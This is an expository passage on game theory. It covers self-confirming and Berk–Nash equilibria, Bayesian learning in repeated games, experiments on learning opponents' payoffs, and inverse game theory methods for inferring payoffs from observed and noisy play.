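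Uncorrected beliefs can also persist in only part of a population. Suppose all players are Timid, and half choose In while the other half stay Out because they believe R is very likely. One person could not keep mixing the two actions in this way, because they would learn from the occasional rounds of In that it pays 0.5 on average. Dekel and colleagues therefore define a heterogeneous version of the equilibrium, in which people in the same role may hold different beliefs as long as each person's beliefs fit the results of their own strategy.

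### How the signal determines the possible errors

If players see both the actions and Nature's draw after each round, the third condition must hold separately for every combination of the two. Each sum then has only one term:

μ̂ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ|θᵢ) σ̂₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|θ₋ᵢ) = p(θ₋ᵢ|θᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|θ₋ᵢ).

Adding up over all the opponents' actions gives μ̂ᵢ = p, so the player's belief about Nature is correct. Dividing by p shows that the conjecture about the opponents is also correct for every draw that occurs. Each player is then best-responding to p and the opponents' actual strategies, and p is the players' common prior. The self-confirming equilibria are therefore the same as the Nash equilibria with that prior. The argument depends on simultaneous moves. In the arbitration game, players could see every action and still learn nothing about a ruling that the arbitrator never makes.

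A signal that reveals less groups several combinations together, and a player's beliefs only have to get their total probability right. More beliefs therefore satisfy the condition, and they can justify more strategies. If players observe nothing, any belief about Nature is possible, and Dekel and colleagues show that every strategy that is not dominated in advance can be part of a self-confirming equilibrium.

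Between these extremes, they find two cases in which self-confirming equilibria still have the same strategies as Nash equilibria with the correct prior. In the first, players observe their own payoffs, and every combination of actions and draws gives a different payoff, so each player can infer the actions and draws from the payoff. In the second, players observe one another's actions and have private values, so a player's payoff depends on the actions and on that player's own type, but not on θ₀ or on anyone else's type. Such a player needs to know only how often the opponents take each action, which the player observes, and may still be entirely wrong about why they take those actions.

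Without private values, seeing the actions may not be enough. In one example, player R's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. R and player C each choose +1 or −1. R earns the product of R's action and type, so R always plays the action equal to the type. C earns the product of R's type and both actions, so C should play +1 and would earn 1 every time.

Suppose C sees R's actions but not R's type or C's own payoff. C knows the odds of the two types but believes that R plays +1 when the type is −1 and tosses a coin when the type is +1. This belief correctly predicts that R plays +1 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. It also implies that the product of R's type and action averages −1/3, so C plays −1 and expects to earn 1/3 but actually earns −1 in every round.

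This example also disproves a proposition in the 2002 draft of *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine. The proposition states that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide if players observe actions but not payoffs and the priors are right about the players' types. In the example, C's prior is exactly right, but the two kinds of equilibrium differ. The published article says instead that they can differ under these conditions, because a player may care about how the opponents' actions vary with Nature's draw.

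In another of their examples, two mistakes cancel. Two players each choose A or B and always receive the same payoff. In state 1, they earn 1 if both choose A. In state 2, they earn 1 if one chooses A and the other B. Every other combination pays nothing. State 1 occurs 10% of the time, but both players believe that it occurs 90% of the time, and each believes that the other plays B. (The article uses a general small probability ε instead of 10%.) Each therefore expects A to pay 1 in state 2, which they believe occurs 10% of the time, and B to pay nothing. Both choose A and earn 1 in state 1, which is 10% of rounds, as often as they expected.

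If they could see each other's actions, each would notice that the other plays A and would have to conclude that state 1 is rare. One of them could then switch to B, and they would earn 1 in 90% of rounds. In this game, payoffs alone restrict the combination of the state's probability and the opponent's strategy but don't identify either one, just as the driver's total delay restricts only the combination of delays on the two segments.

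### Players with different priors

Economists sometimes analyse Nash equilibria in which players have different priors. The players know one another's strategies but permanently disagree about the probabilities of Nature's draws. Dekel and colleagues argue that learning is unlikely to lead to such an equilibrium, because players whose observations let them learn each other's strategies tend to learn the probabilities as well.

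They give an example with a column player and two row players. Nature chooses L or R with equal probability. The column player sees the choice and earns 1 for matching it, so this player plays l after L and r after R. Each row player chooses between U, which pays 3/4, and D. D pays the first row player 1 if the column player plays l and 0 otherwise. It pays the second row player 1 if the column player plays r and 0 otherwise.

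Now suppose that the first row player thinks L has a 90% chance and the second thinks R has a 90% chance. Both know the column player's strategy, so both expect 0.9 from D and choose it. With these priors, this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the row players can see the column player's actions, they will see l and r equally often. D is worth only 1/2 to each of them, so both must play U in any self-confirming equilibrium. If they see nothing, a self-confirming equilibrium can have them playing D, but it can also have them making any other choice.

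The example needs a third player for the same reason as the arbitration game. Dekel and colleagues prove that, with two players and private values, a common prior with the same possible types can support any strategies that different priors support. Neither player's choice depends on their beliefs about the odds of their own types, so replacing those beliefs with the opponent's produces such a common prior.

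Persistent disagreement can survive learning in special cases. Suppose the payoffs, which are the same for both players, come from one of two tables:

| | Left table: L | Left table: R | Right table: L | Right table: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The row player is sure that the left table applies and so plays U. The column player is sure that the right table applies and so plays R. They each earn 0, the payoff for (U, R) in both tables, so observing actions and payoffs will never settle their disagreement. If both knew the true table, they could earn 1 each.

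Dekel and colleagues accept that different priors may make sense if players reach an equilibrium by reasoning instead of learning. They doubt that this happens often, because the calculations are hard and reasoning alone may not tell players which of several equilibria to play.

### Knowing the other players' payoffs

So far, players have learned only from experience, without considering what their opponents would want to do. In the stopping game, player 1 could discover the mistake by reasoning alone if player 1 knew that player 2 gets 1 from sharing and 0 from spoiling. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) adds such reasoning to define rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium.

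All the players know the course of play and one another's payoffs. A player's strategy must be optimal at every point in the game that the strategy does not rule out, even if play never gets there. Players may expect each opponent to use only strategies that meet the same requirements, given beliefs the opponent could reasonably hold. In the stopping game, player 1 could always continue, so player 2's strategy cannot rule out reaching player 2's move. Player 2 must therefore plan to share, and player 1 must expect this and so continues.

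In the arbitration game, whether the quiet outcome survives when everyone knows everyone's payoffs depends on the arbitrator's payoffs. Let x be what the arbitrator gains by favouring partner 2 over partner 1 if partner 1 complained, and let y be the gain if partner 2 complained. If both are positive, the arbitrator will favour partner 2 in either case, and partner 2 can work this out and complains. If both are negative, partner 1 complains for the same reason. If x and y have opposite signs, the best ruling depends on who the arbitrator thinks complained. The partners can disagree about what the arbitrator thinks, so the quiet outcome survives.

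Information about payoffs and observed play can together rule out outcomes that neither rules out alone. In another three-player example, player 1's choice keeps player 2 from moving, while player 3 moves and everyone sees it. Observed play alone doesn't rule out this outcome, because player 1 could believe anything about what player 2 would do. Payoff information alone doesn't rule it out either, because player 2 could be wrong about player 3. But when player 1 knows player 2's payoffs and also knows that player 2 has seen what player 3 does, player 1 can deduce player 2's best move and would do better by letting player 2 make it.

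The concept does not require a strategy to be optimal at points that the player's own strategy rules out. If player 1 makes a move that seems irrational, player 2 may conclude that player 1's payoffs differ from what everyone thought. Dekel and colleagues prove that their predictions still hold when there are small doubts about payoffs, provided that doubts about different players are independent. The predictions of a rule that required optimality everywhere would not be robust in this way. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) extend the concept to players who only partly observe how each round of the game ended.

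### Predicting opponents without knowing their payoffs

A player can learn to predict an opponent's behaviour without learning the payoffs behind it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove a result of this kind in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Players repeat a game forever, see all past actions, and know only their own payoffs. Each starts with a belief about the opponents' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes's rule and maximises discounted payoffs. If each player's belief gives positive probability to every event that can really happen, then with probability 1 the players' forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

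A simple sufficient condition is that each player's belief contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually use. Suppose a player gives probability 0.01 to the opponent's true strategy, which involves no randomisation. Then the probability the player assigns in advance to the opponent's actual sequence of moves is always at least 0.01. This probability is the product of the probabilities the player gives to the opponent's actual next move in each round. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 0.01, the player can give that move a probability below 0.9 in at most 43 rounds, however long the game lasts.

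The player's forecasts may still be wrong about what the opponent would do after a history that never occurs. The forecasts also need not reveal any payoffs. If the opponent has played Left a thousand times, Left may be the opponent's best action whatever the player does, or it may only be the best response to what the player has been doing.

Jordan (1991), in *Bayesian Learning in Normal Form Games*, instead assumes that players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They know their own payoff functions and have a common prior over everyone's, with different players' payoffs independent. In each round they play a Bayesian equilibrium given what they have seen so far, ignoring future rounds. Jordan proves that their expectations about play converge, with probability 1, to the set of Nash equilibria of the true game. They converge even though the observed actions rule out only payoff functions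 under which players would have acted differently, and usually leave many others possible.

The main objection to both results is that they assume much of the coordination they set out to explain. Jordan's players start with the same prior and already play an equilibrium for it. Kalai and Lehrer's players can have different priors, but each prior has to allow for what the other players will actually do, which depends on those players' priors.

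Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each believes that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The best response is to count the opponent's past heads and tails and choose the side that wins against the more common one. Apart from ties, this rule is deterministic. Under a player's belief, any particular infinite sequence of moves has probability zero, including the one that the opponent's rule will produce. Neither belief therefore contains a grain of truth, even though each allows for every possible bias.

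Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that in many games, if players' beliefs cover a rich enough and suitably symmetric set of strategies, their best responses fall outside the set that they can learn to predict. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion for players who are uncertain of each other's payoffs. In some games, no learning rule lets perfectly rational players predict each other even approximately. A player acts on a prediction, and the opponent's response to that action makes the prediction wrong.

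The theorems therefore apply only if players can learn to predict each other. Such players will end up close to equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, but only special priors guarantee that players can learn to make these predictions.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player may consider the true model possible but be unable to single it out from the data. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) studies players who may have excluded the true model from the start. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to a belief that gives positive probability only to the candidate models closest to the truth. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of observations to the candidate's, averaged over the actions the player takes. The name refers to Berk, a statistician who showed in the 1960s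 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the closest candidates when all of them are false.

Suppose a firm faces an average price of 11 − 2Q, but is certain that the slope is 1 and tries to learn only the intercept α in α − Q. Its unit cost is 0 in half the rounds and 4 in the other half, and it knows the cost before choosing its output. Given α, it produces (α − cost)/2. With normal noise, the closest candidate is the α that makes the average forecast error zero. The two requirements meet at α = 8:

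| Unit cost | Output | Price the firm expects | True average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The firm's forecasts are right on average but wrong by 1 in each row, and it earns an average of 9 per round when it could earn 10.625. The firm already has the evidence it needs to correct its beliefs. If the noise has variance one and the firm had given the true demand curve any positive probability, the odds in favour of that curve against α = 8 would grow by a factor of 100 in about nine rounds. The firm therefore needs to consider more models, whereas a non-identified learner needs different data or further assumptions.

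The two problems can also occur together. If the cost were always 0, the firm would settle at an output of 11/3 and predict its average price exactly, so it could not detect from the data that it had ruled out the true demand curve. When the candidates include the truth, the smallest divergence is zero, so a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also identify everything that matters for the players' choices, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

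| Concept | What beliefs must match | What they can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The other players' actual strategies | Nothing, if players know the payoffs |
| Self-confirming (1993 version) | The observed course of play | Moves that play never reaches |
| Conjectural | The player's signal | Anything the signal does not reveal |
| Subjective | The results of the actions the player takes | The results of other actions, and the reasons for what the player sees |
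| Berk–Nash | The data, as closely as the candidates allow | Even the data |

### Experiments on guessing the game

Oechssler and Schipper (2003), in *Can you guess the game you are playing?*, tested whether people learn the game itself, not only how their opponents behave. Pairs of subjects repeatedly played games in which each player had two actions and knew only their own payoffs. The experimenters paid subjects for correctly guessing their opponents' payoff structure from a short list. According to the 2000 working paper, the experimenters wanted to know whether subjects learned features such as the opponent's best replies and, separately, whether subjects played an equilibrium regardless of what they had learned.

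A subject's beliefs about the opponent can fit everything the subject observes and still be wrong. Suppose the subject chooses Up or Down, the opponent chooses Left or Right, and play settles at (Up, Left). Leaving out ties, the opponent's best replies can follow four patterns: always Left, always Right, Left against Up and Right against Down, or the reverse. If the opponent is best-responding, steady play at (Up, Left) rules out two of these but cannot distinguish "always Left" from "Left against Up and Right against Down". A subject who picks the wrong one is playing an equilibrium of the game they believe they are in, which is not the real game. If Up is the subject's best response to Left, (Up, Left) is also an equilibrium of the real game.

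Dekel and colleagues (2004) show that with private values, where subjects know their own payoffs, every self-confirming equilibrium of a fixed game is a Nash equilibrium of that game if subjects also observe their opponents' actions. This holds whatever the subjects believe about their opponents' payoffs. A wrong belief about those payoffs matters only if a subject considers switching actions. Suppose the subject earns 2 at (Up, Left), 3 at (Down, Right) and nothing elsewhere. Switching from Up to Down would eventually raise the subject's payoff if the opponent responded by switching to Right, but not if the opponent always prefers Left.

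Later experiments suggest that people can learn others' preferences when a game allows it. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson used simple games with successive moves to test whether subjects could apply what they had learned about others' preferences to new situations. They found significant learning, and subjects' scores on surveys of autism-spectrum tendencies helped predict how much they learned.

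Subjects who know each other's money payoffs may still not know each other's preferences, because some people also care about fairness or about what others receive. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017) studied this in several games with two actions per player in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*. Subjects played equilibrium strategies more often when the experimenters told them the other players' preferences over the outcomes.

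People may also fill gaps in the evidence predictably. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects looked at histories of play from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They built models of the strategies behind the histories and correctly identified several kinds. When different strategies fitted a history equally well, the subjects tended to infer one that punishes defection.

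## What observed play reveals about another player's payoffs

Someone who watches a game, such as a wildlife agency tracking poachers, often sees what the players do but not what they gain from it. To infer the payoffs, the observer must assume some link between payoffs and behaviour, usually that each player best-responds to the others. Research on such inferences is called inverse game theory. Its basic difficulty is that different payoff functions can lead to the same behaviour.

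### Payoff changes that leave behaviour the same

Let u(a, b) be a player's payoff from action a when the other players choose b, and add a term W(b) that depends only on what the others do. If the others' choices follow a distribution σ, the average payoff from action a becomes

Σ σ(b)[u(a, b) + W(b)] = Σ σ(b)u(a, b) + Σ σ(b)W(b).

The last sum is the same for every a, so the difference between any two actions' average payoffs stays the same, and so does the best response to every σ. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number changes the size of these differences but not their signs, so it doesn't affect best responses either.

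Two payoff functions are strategically equivalent if they differ only by a term W(b), though some authors also allow positive rescaling. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) lists several competing definitions. Some preserve only the equilibria in which nobody randomises, while others preserve the best responses to every mixed strategy.

Strategically equivalent players can want very different outcomes. The table below shows a player's original payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma and altered payoffs that subtract 4 whenever the opponent cooperates.

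| Player's action | Original, opponent cooperates | Original, opponent defects | Altered, opponent cooperates | Altered, opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both versions, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so the player always defects. But the original player prefers mutual cooperation (3) to mutual defection (1), while the altered player prefers mutual defection (1) to mutual cooperation (−1), so only the original player would accept an enforceable agreement to cooperate. If both players have the altered payoffs, mutual defection is the best outcome for both, so there is no dilemma. An observer who sees only defection cannot tell which payoffs the players have.

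The proof assumes that the player's action does not influence what the others do, which may be false if the game repeats. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous action. A player with the original payoffs does best to cooperate in every round, provided a payoff in the next round is worth at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff now. A player with the altered payoffs still does best to defect in every round, so steady cooperation would rule out the altered payoffs.

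Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, describe another ambiguity, which arises in games where the player's actions affect which state comes next. Suppose the player's payoff in each state x is changed by adding a bonus h(x) and subtracting the discounted average of the next state's bonus. Over the whole future, these changes cancel except for the first bonus, which the player receives whatever it does. The player's choices therefore stay the same, although its payoffs in every state may be different.

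Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves a converse for one-shot games. If a rule that changes payoffs one outcome at a time preserves best responses in every game, it must consist of a positive rescaling plus an opponent-only term. The same holds for rules that always preserve the set of Nash equilibria. In a particular game, other changes can also leave behaviour the same. For example, raising the original player's payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 2 doubles the gain from defecting against a defector but leaves the gain against a cooperator at 2. No rescaling or opponent-only term could produce this change, yet defecting is still the best response to everything. An observer of best responses therefore always faces the ambiguity from strategic equivalence and rescaling, and in some games faces more.

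### The payoffs that fit an equilibrium

Suppose the observer knows that the players' mixed strategies x and y form a Nash equilibrium. Let A be player 1's payoff matrix, and write (Ay)ᵢ for the average payoff from action i against y. Player 1's overall payoff v is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often player 1 uses each action. In equilibrium no action earns more than v. If an action that player 1 uses earned less than v, another would have to earn more to bring the average up to v, which is impossible. Therefore

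(Ay)ᵢ = v for every action i that player 1 uses, and

(Ay)ᵢ ≤ v for every other action.

The feasible payoff set contains every matrix that meets these conditions for some v. It always contains the zero matrix, because a player whose payoff is always zero has no reason to change strategy. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that any strategy profile is an equilibrium when payoffs are constant.

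The same equilibrium play can be consistent with payoffs that create opposite incentives. Suppose that in equilibrium player 1 mixes between Up and Down, while player 2 plays Left a quarter of the time and Right otherwise. Let g_L and g_R be player 1's gains from choosing Up rather than Down against Left and Right. Both actions must give player 1 the same expected payoff, so g_L/4 + 3g_R/4 = 0, or g_L = −3g_R. Gains of 3 and −1 satisfy this equation, and so do −3 and 1. Player 1's best response to Left is Up in the first case and Down in the second. An observer who knows the equilibrium exactly therefore still cannot predict what player 1 would do if player 2 always played Left.

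In practice, the observer also has to estimate the strategies. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how many rounds this takes. In its model, two players, each with n actions, use the same equilibrium strategies in every round, and their payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The observer's estimate of the feasible set must be accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. It is accurate if every matrix in the true set is within ε, entry by entry, of some matrix in the estimated set, and vice versa.

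A tiny change in play can greatly change the feasible set. Suppose that player 2 always takes the same action, and that player 1's two actions then give player 1 payoffs a and b. If player 1 always chooses the action with payoff b, the feasible set contains every pair (a, b) with b ≥ a. If player 1 chooses the other action with any small positive probability π, the set contains only pairs with a = b. The pair (−1, 1) is in the larger set, but the nearest pair in the smaller set is (0, 0), which differs by 1 in each entry. If π is one in a million, an observer who watches 10,000 rounds has a 99% chance of never seeing the rare action and so being unable to tell which set is right. Barbara and colleagues prove that because π can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of rounds is enough to learn the feasible set for every exact equilibrium.

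The problem becomes solvable if each action that a player uses has a probability of at least π_min. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is then

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is the number of rounds needed to see the rare actions at least once. With π_min = 1% and δ = 5%, it is about 300. The second term is the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies, and it quadruples when ε halves. A simple method achieves this rate. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns all the payoffs for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

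The observer can also allow for small mistakes by assuming only that no player could gain more than α by switching. In the example, choosing the rare action lowers player 1's average payoff by π(b − a), so b − a need only be at most α/π, instead of zero. If π is much smaller than α, this limit exceeds 2, the largest possible difference, so it rules nothing out and the abrupt change disappears. For small ε, the number of rounds needed is of order (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as much data.

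These rates describe how accurately an observer can estimate the feasible set, not its size. Even with unlimited data on the player who mixes between Up and Down, the observer would know only that g_L = −3g_R.

### One equilibrium, very different games

The feasible set is especially large when the players do not randomise, because the observer then gets only inequalities. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with a stag hunt, a game in which two players each do best by choosing the same action as the other. An observer who sees both players choose Stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to Hare alone. The table gives either player's payoffs in the true game and in two other games that fit the observation.

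| | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag against Stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hare against Stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag against Hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare against Hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both Stag; both Hare | Both Stag | Both Stag; one Stag and one Hare |

If player 2 switched to Hare, player 1's best response would be Hare in the true game but Stag in both alternatives. Seeing both players choose Hare on another occasion would rule out both alternatives, but players who have settled on Stag may never do so. Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only payoffs that support every equilibrium of the true game. They acknowledge that this is impractical because computing even one equilibrium can be intractable.

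### Learning from noisy choices

Real players often choose inferior actions, and the frequency of these mistakes contains information about payoffs. In the most common model of quantal response, a player whose actions have average payoffs U(a) chooses each with probability

P(a) = exp(ηU(a)) / Σ exp(ηU(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. The number η measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. At η = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as η grows the player comes closer to always best-responding. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

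log[P(a)/P(a′)] = η[U(a) − U(a′)].

Each U(a) is a weighted sum of payoffs, with the opponents' choice frequencies as weights. If the observer knows η, the choice frequencies therefore give linear equations in the player's unknown payoffs, with one fewer equation than the player has actions. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose this way given how the others behave.

Suppose η is 1 and the original prisoner's dilemma player faces an opponent who cooperates half the time. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so the player defects with probability e^1.5/(1 + e^1.5), or about 82%. An observer who sees this frequency can infer that defecting earns 1.5 more on average. The zero matrix no longer fits, since it predicts defection 50% of the time.

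Changing a player's payoffs by a term that depends only on the opponent's action leaves the predicted defection rate at 82%, because the term cancels from U(a) − U(a′). A gain from defecting of 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector also predicts 82%, because it too averages 1.5. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, a player's noisy choices identify only payoffs averaged over the opponent's strategy, not the payoff from each combination of actions, without further assumptions.

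Zero-sum games are more informative because both players' choices depend on the same payoff matrix. Adding W(b) to player 1's payoff subtracts it from the payoff of player 2, who chooses b. Unless W is constant, player 2's behaviour would change and reveal the addition.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies such games. If the players have m and n actions, the frequencies of those actions give m + n − 2 equations for mn unknown payoffs. With three actions each, there are four equations for nine unknowns. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every payoff is a known linear combination of d unknown numbers, the vector θ. The equations become Xθ = c, where the observer can compute X and c from the players' strategies and η. Liao and colleagues prove that θ is unique if and only if X has rank d, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

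Consider a seeker who searches one of two places and a hider who uses one of them. The seeker wins θ₁ from the hider for a find in place 1 and θ₂ for a find in place 2. If the seeker searches place 1 with probability μ and the hider uses it with probability ν, the equations are

νθ₁ − (1 − ν)θ₂ = (1/η) log[μ/(1 − μ)]

μθ₁ − (1 − μ)θ₂ = −(1/η) log[ν/(1 − ν)].

The determinant of the coefficient matrix is μ − ν, so the observer can recover both values whenever μ and ν differ. With θ₁ = 3, θ₂ = 1 and η = 1, the seeker searches place 1 about 51% of the time and the hider uses it about 26% of the time. Solving the equations with these frequencies gives 3 and 1. In an exact Nash equilibrium, both players would choose place 1 a quarter of the time, and the observer could recover only the ratio of the two values.

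If the two places are equally valuable, both players choose each half the time. The equations then imply only that θ₁ = θ₂, so values of (1, 1) and (5, 5) predict the same play. In such cases, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of all θ that satisfy the equations and whose length is at most a preset limit. Their estimate approaches the true set at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. When θ is unique, their estimate of the payoff matrix converges at the same rate. When θ is not unique, the estimated set depends heavily on the preset limit. In the seeker's game with equal values, the limit alone determines how large those values can be.

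Even when the rank condition holds, θ may be only weakly identified, for example when the two places are almost equally valuable and μ − ν is close to zero. Liu and Lin examined data on whether American Airlines and Southwest served the same US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of 2,204 observations, so the data contained little information about how American behaved without it. Among the identifiable payoff differences that depended on Southwest's presence, even the one for which the data were most favourable had an interval 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much information.

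### Payoff scale and rationality

The analysis so far assumes that the observer knows η. An observer who does not know η also cannot determine the scale of the payoffs, because payoffs affect choices only through the product ηU(a). A player with twice the payoffs and half the η would also defect 82% of the time, so the observer cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

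The problem affects anyone who uses η to measure rationality. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits this model to the choices of language models and notes that multiplying all payoffs by s divides the fitted η by s. Fitted values can therefore be meaningfully compared across games only if the payoffs are in comparable units.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) extend the method of Liao and colleagues to an unknown η. They write the noise level as a temperature τ = 1/η and fix the length of θ at a known value, such as 1. They prove that the observer can then recover both θ and τ if and only if X has rank d and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The second condition follows from the first, because when X has rank d, a nonzero θ always makes play uneven. The errors in both estimates shrink at the rate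 1/√N.

Fixing the length of θ amounts to choosing a unit of payoff. If the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, an observer who assumes a length of 1 will estimate a temperature of 0.4. The ratios between payoffs will still be right, and so will predictions of how the player responds to a different opponent in the same game. But the observer won't know how large a payment would change the player's behaviour. Payments of known size can supply the missing unit.

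### Several equilibria for the same payoffs

Many different payoffs may fit the same observed equilibrium. The same payoffs can also lead to several kinds of play. Freihaut and Ramponi turn to noisy choices partly because they expect noise to make the equilibrium unique. It does in zero-sum games, but *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) gives an example showing that it does not in general.

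Two firms decide whether to enter a market. Entering pays −3.5, plus 10.5 if the other firm also enters, and staying out pays nothing. With η = 1, an equilibrium in which both firms enter with probability p must satisfy

log[p/(1 − p)] = −3.5 + 10.5p.

This equation has three solutions: about 0.047, 0.204 and 0.999. Suppose half of the markets are in the lowest equilibrium and half in the highest. The average entry rate is then about 52%, or log odds of 0.09, but the true payoffs would imply log odds of 2 at that rate. An observer who treats the pooled data as coming from one equilibrium therefore uses an equation that the true payoffs do not satisfy.

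If the observer can tell the two groups of markets apart, though, they can solve for both unknown payoffs. Each group gives one equation in the two unknowns, and the solution is −3.5 and 10.5. De Paula notes that multiple equilibria can sometimes improve identification by adding variation to the data. More often, researchers assume that markets with the same conditions are all in the same equilibrium.

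Economists have studied this problem most in entry games where the firms know things that the economist does not. Suppose firm i earns uᵢ if it enters alone and uᵢ − 1 if its rival also enters. Both firms know u₁ and u₂, but the economist knows only that they are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 2. In a ninth of markets, both numbers are between 0 and 1, so exactly one firm can profitably enter, but the payoffs do not determine which one.

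Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete. The definition of identifiability used so far assumes that each parameter implies one distribution of the data, but in an incomplete model a parameter may imply a set of distributions, as *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) explains. In the example, firm 1 could enter alone in between three-ninths and four-ninths of markets. If it always gets the contested markets, it will enter alone in four-ninths of markets and firm 2 in three-ninths. An economist who ignores this could conclude that firm 1 is more profitable, even though the two firms have identical payoffs.

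Tamer showed that the data can still identify the payoffs in some incomplete models. One way is to count the entrants and ignore which firms they are, as earlier studies of entry had done. In the example, every contested market has exactly one entrant, whichever firm it is. If we replace the loss of 1 from facing a rival with an unknown d between 0 and 2, both firms enter in ((2 − d)/3)² of markets, so an observed share of 1/9 implies d = 1. This method fails if firms prefer to enter together, because one equilibrium may then have two entrants and another none.

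Tamer's theorem uses a variable that affects only one firm's profit and can take extreme values. At those extremes, that firm's decision is certain, so the other firm faces an ordinary one-person choice that reveals its payoffs. De Paula suggests the distance between two airports as an approximate example. Ciliberto and Tamer found that longer distances strongly reduced Southwest's payoff from serving a route but slightly raised those of traditional carriers. Long routes therefore show how the other carriers behave when Southwest is unlikely to enter. Because the evidence comes from extreme cases, estimates can improve more slowly than usual as data accumulate.

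Without such a variable, the economist may only be able to bound the payoffs. In an example from Jovanovic, two players each face a random cost of entering, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each gets a benefit θ < 1 from entering only if the other enters too. Staying out together is always an equilibrium, and entering together is one if both costs are at most θ, which has probability θ². Suppose both players enter in 16% of markets. If λ is the probability that they enter when both equilibria exist, then λθ² = 0.16. This holds if θ = 0.4 and λ = 1, but also if θ = 0.8 and λ = 1/4. Because λ is unknown, the identified set is every θ from 0.4 up to, but not including, 1.

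*An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) studies a two-firm entry game in which λ describes how the firms select an equilibrium. It shows that leaving λ unrestricted gives the sharp identified set, which contains only the parameters that the model and the data cannot rule out. An economist can narrow this set by restricting λ, for example by assuming that each firm is equally likely to get a contested market. But de Paula warns that a new policy may change which equilibrium players expect, so a selection rule that fits past data may not hold afterwards.

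Predictions can therefore be uncertain even when the payoffs are known. In a model of firms that enter and leave a market over time, *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) finds that equilibrium selection can strongly affect predictions about which firm benefits from an entry subsidy. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) allows for both unknown selection and payoffs that the data only partially identify.

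### Assumptions or sets

Observers have narrowed the feasible set by assuming a particular form of noise, a known payoff scale, zero-sum payoffs or a rule for selecting equilibria. Critics can object that each of these assumptions identifies the payoffs by ruling out others that fit the observed play just as well. If the assumption is wrong, more data will only make the observer more confident in a wrong answer.

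In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show that conclusions from observed play depend heavily on the assumptions about noise. They model noise as a random term added to each action's payoff. They prove that if these terms can have any distributions with mean zero, a quantal response equilibrium can match any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 in any finite game, even if the terms are independent of one another.

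Suppose that cooperating actually pays 1 more than defecting on average. A random term with mean zero has an 82% chance of adding 1.1 to the payoff from defecting and otherwise subtracts about 5. The player defects whenever the term is positive, and so defects 82% of the time. An observer who assumes the usual form of noise with η = 1 would infer that defecting pays 1.5 more, and would be wrong even about which action is better on average. Haile and colleagues cite a result by Berry that, for any given noise distribution, only one set of payoff differences fits the choice frequencies, so the distribution the observer assumes determines the payoff differences they infer.

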